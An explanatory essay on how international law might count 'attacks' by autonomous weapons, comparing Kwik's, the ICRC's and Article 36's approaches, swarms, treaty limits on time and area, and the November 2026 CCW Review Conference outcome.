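At noon, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander activates it again, this time against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, uses this example to introduce a paper by its researcher Jonathan Kwik. How many attacks the commander launched that day depends on the unit:

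| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 |
| Each target | 8 |
| Strikes close together in time and space (Kwik's method) | 5 |
| Each activation | 2 |

Kwik also describes a "signature" reading, which groups all shots at targets that share a characteristic. Taken literally, it could make the shots at all eight tanks a single attack, even though the two activations were three hours apart.

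### Kwik's middle course

In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Kwik argues that counting each shot as a separate attack would rule out autonomous weapons, because the weapon would have to wait for a person to make a new legal determination before it fired again. Kwik also argues that counting each activation as one attack would permit extensive autonomous activity, since a single determination would cover all the strikes that followed, whether they went on for six minutes or six days.

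Kwik rejects both readings as inconsistent with the principles and practice of targeting. He proposes grouping strikes by how close they are in time and space, which gives five attacks in the tank example. The institute's summary does not explain this total, but a count consistent with his method may be one attack for the platoon's four tanks, which were presumably close together, and four for the tanks in the city, which were each on a different route.

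On Kwik's account, whether strikes count as one attack or several determines how often the commander's duties to verify targets and to cancel an attack arise, and which strikes the commander may weigh together when judging proportionality. One assessment could cover all four tanks in the platoon, but in the city the commander would have to consider each tank's surroundings separately.

The method is harder to apply when the commander doesn't know where the targets are. In the farmland case, the weapon finds the five vehicles itself, so the commander only learns afterwards how far apart they were. If two were travelling together, there might be four attacks instead of five. Kwik intends the method to tell commanders how much autonomous activity they may group into one attack. To use it for the farmland flight, a commander would probably have to set a distance and a time beyond which the weapon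 must stop and wait for a new judgement. Kwik's criterion doesn't fix either figure, because what counts as close depends on the context. Two armies could therefore divide the same raid differently, though neither could plausibly treat a day-long hunt for targets across a province as one attack.

### The ICRC's answer and the mine analogy

The ICRC counts a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if the weapon strikes that target several times at once. It adds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the tank example contains eight attacks, four beginning at noon and four at three o'clock. The farmland flight contains five, all beginning at launch, even if the weapon hits the last vehicle nearly six hours later.

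The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree, and gives two reasons for its view. The first is that humans must make the legal assessments and can only make them before activation, because the weapon needs no human action afterwards. This reason is strongest for an unsupervised weapon, since a supervisor who can stop a strike has another chance to assess it.

The second reason is an analogy with mines. Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 rules on mines, applies several of the usual rules on attacks when someone lays a mine. For example, it prohibits placing a mine if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and requires a warning, if circumstances permit, when the placement may affect civilians. If these rules applied only when the mine exploded, perhaps months later, nobody might be present to follow them.

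The mine analogy explains why the law has to reach back to the last human decision, but a mine stays where someone put it. The person laying it can study that stretch of road, whereas a flying weapon may strike anywhere in its search area. The history of mines also suggests that one judgement at the start gives too little protection. The 1996 rules added requirements such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines remain active. A year later, according to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states decided that these requirements were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

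Counting each strike as a separate attack prevents a commander from justifying a bad strike by averaging it with better ones. Treating the attacks as starting at launch also helps, because the duty to cancel then applies throughout the six-hour search. But one person still has to judge all the farmland attacks at launch, without knowing whether the weapon will find five vehicles or none. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and time.

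The advocacy group Article 36 wants a person to make a new judgement before a machine moves from one attack to the next. If attacks are counted as the ICRC counts them, this rule would prevent any weapon from engaging two targets in a row on its own. A ship's gun that had shot down one missile could not fire at a second until a person had made that judgement. The group does not want this result. Its *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, says that states should regulate missile defences such as Iron Dome but not prohibit them. Operators of these systems can understand what will trigger them and control where and for how long they run.

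Article 36's rule therefore only works if an attack is defined broadly enough to cover several incoming missiles. The ICRC can define an attack more narrowly because it does not require a pause between attacks. If a weapon were sent after five vehicles, the ICRC would ask whether the commander could ensure beforehand that every possible strike was lawful. Article 36 would also ask whether the five strikes were one attack and, if not, who made the next judgement.

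### Bombardment and swarms

Article 51(5)(a), the rule on bombarding towns, already bars attackers from treating some separate targets as one. Four tanks guarding a city's routes would probably count as separate objectives, so an army could not lawfully shell the whole city to hit them.

It is less clear whether the rule restricts a weapon that aims at each tank individually. A government could say that such a weapon attacks the tanks as four objectives, since it drops nothing on the streets between them. A critic could reply that the commander treated them as one objective by making a single judgement about all four. The government's reading seems closer to the rule's main purpose of stopping area bombardment. But states extended the same rule to mines in 1996, although a mine also responds to whatever sets it off. The rule can therefore restrict how self-triggering weapons are spread through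 a town, as well as where shells are dropped.

Swarms make the question more urgent, because one order could release many armed drones. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) describes swarms as networked, mobile and autonomous, and reports that the United States, China and several European countries had invested in them.

In *Regulating armed swarms under international law* (2024), Mike Pollard argues that a swarm can itself count as a bombardment. He interprets the treaty in good faith and by the ordinary meaning of its words, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires. He uses the time when a commander authorises the swarm as his reference point and concludes that many deployments would be unlawful. An earlier version, *Regulating armed drone swarms under international law* (2023), says that this argument could restrict swarms significantly but could not support a complete ban.

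Pollard calls the swarm a bombardment but relies on Article 51(5)(b), the proportionality rule, rather than Article 51(5)(a), the rule about bombardment. Proportionality applies to every attack, so it is unclear what the label adds. It may help him treat the whole deployment as one event, judged when the commander authorises it, but the harm from all its strikes would then be assessed together, which can strengthen or weaken the protection of civilians. The label would matter more under Article 51(5)(a), where it could stop a commander from treating military objectives scattered across a city as a single objective.

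Pollard's main example, a swarm told to kill all males of military age, would violate the rule of distinction whether it counted as one attack or many. A swarm that attacks only tanks is the harder case, and he accepts that it might satisfy distinction. The ICRC has a separate concern that complex swarms may behave in ways nobody designed into the individual drones. If a commander can predict a swarm's behaviour only as a range of probabilities, the ICRC doubts that the commander can direct it or limit its effects as the law requires.

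### Is "control over individual attacks" circular?

Article 36's 2024 submission still calls for "human understanding and control over individual attacks". A critic can object that this is circular, because the group fears that governments will stretch the meaning of "attack" but defines the human control it requires in terms of attacks. This requirement would weaken as the meaning broadened. For example, a government that calls a six-hour search one attack could say that its commander controlled the attack by choosing when and where to launch the weapon.

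Article 36 can answer that an attack may be no larger than what the commander is able to understand. It would start with the commander's understanding, rather than first deciding how large the attack is and then asking whether the commander controlled it. Commanders are legally required to verify targets and weigh expected harm, which they cannot do for a launch whose consequences they cannot assess. Article 36 proposes a rule close to this, under which users would have to limit a weapon's duration and area enough "to meaningfully apply existing legal rules".

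This answer removes the circularity, but it leaves open how much understanding is enough. A government could interpret "understanding" as loosely as it interpreted "attack". Still, investigators could examine what objects could trigger the weapon, what the commander knew about traffic on the roads, and how old that information was. They could not determine where an attack ended in the same way, because the treaty gives no test for it.

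This answer also does not guarantee small attacks. A commander with live images of all twenty square kilometres of farmland could understand more than a commander with only a map, and so might be entitled to launch a larger attack.

### Limits written into a treaty

A treaty could avoid much of this argument by limiting how people use the weapon, regardless of what counts as an attack. Richard Moyes developed this approach in *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36. He contrasted weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as ordinary artillery, with those that apply it to a "what". For the second kind, he wanted a legal duty to control when, where and for how long the weapon operates. He also wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, change their own target profiles or use profiles that nobody can adequately understand.

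The limits matter because a target profile only approximates what its designer intended. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under any weight above ten kilograms, whether from a soldier, a child or an animal. Heat profiles have the same weakness. Suppose an area contains one armoured vehicle and nine tractors that all match the same profile. A weapon that strikes once, and is equally likely to meet any of them first, has only a one-in-ten chance of hitting the armoured vehicle. Confining the weapon to a field without tractors would remove the risk of hitting one, even without an agreed definition of an attack.

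In its 2024 submission, Article 36 adds that states should regulate the process as well as the machine. A drone may strike a target chosen by its operator in the morning, then strike another selected by a separate computer and sensor system in the afternoon. The drone would be part of an autonomous weapon system only in the second strike. The group therefore wants a short treaty that sets general duties and leaves states to judge particular technologies against them later.

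The CCW expert group's "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as talks proceed, took up several of these ideas. The November 2024 version included limits on the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation". Article 36 welcomed these limits in its briefing for the March 2025 session, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, but objected that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a weapon and its likely effects in context. The gap is serious because a commander needs that understanding to know how strict the limits should be. The June 2026 draft called for a human assessment of legal obligations, but that phrase does not specify how many targets one assessment may cover.

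If the farmland commander had to limit the weapon to two strikes on tanks, in one empty valley and within twenty minutes, it would matter much less whether those strikes counted as one attack or two. But a general duty to limit duration does not set the limit at twenty minutes, and another commander might consider six hours limited enough.

States have agreed on numerical limits in earlier treaties. In 1907 they required unanchored naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they carry fewer than ten submunitions and each is designed to detect and engage a single target. Those rules covered fairly specific devices. A single time limit for all autonomous weapons would be harder to justify, because an hour could be too long in a market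 town and needlessly short in empty ocean.

According to Article 36, some governments are also concerned about scope and do not want a discussion of autonomous weapons to include defences against missiles, rockets and mortars. This is one reason some of them speak only of "lethal" autonomous weapons systems. The group replies that such defences can already meet the proposed limits, so including them would not mean banning them.

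### What the 2026 Review Conference decided

States considered the next step at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

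The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

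The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The text could therefore set limits on targets, area and time without being binding. Armed forces could put such limits into their manuals, but a state that ignored them would not be breaking a treaty. Article 36 argued in 2024 that negotiations should take place where no single country could block them, as any party to the CCW still can.
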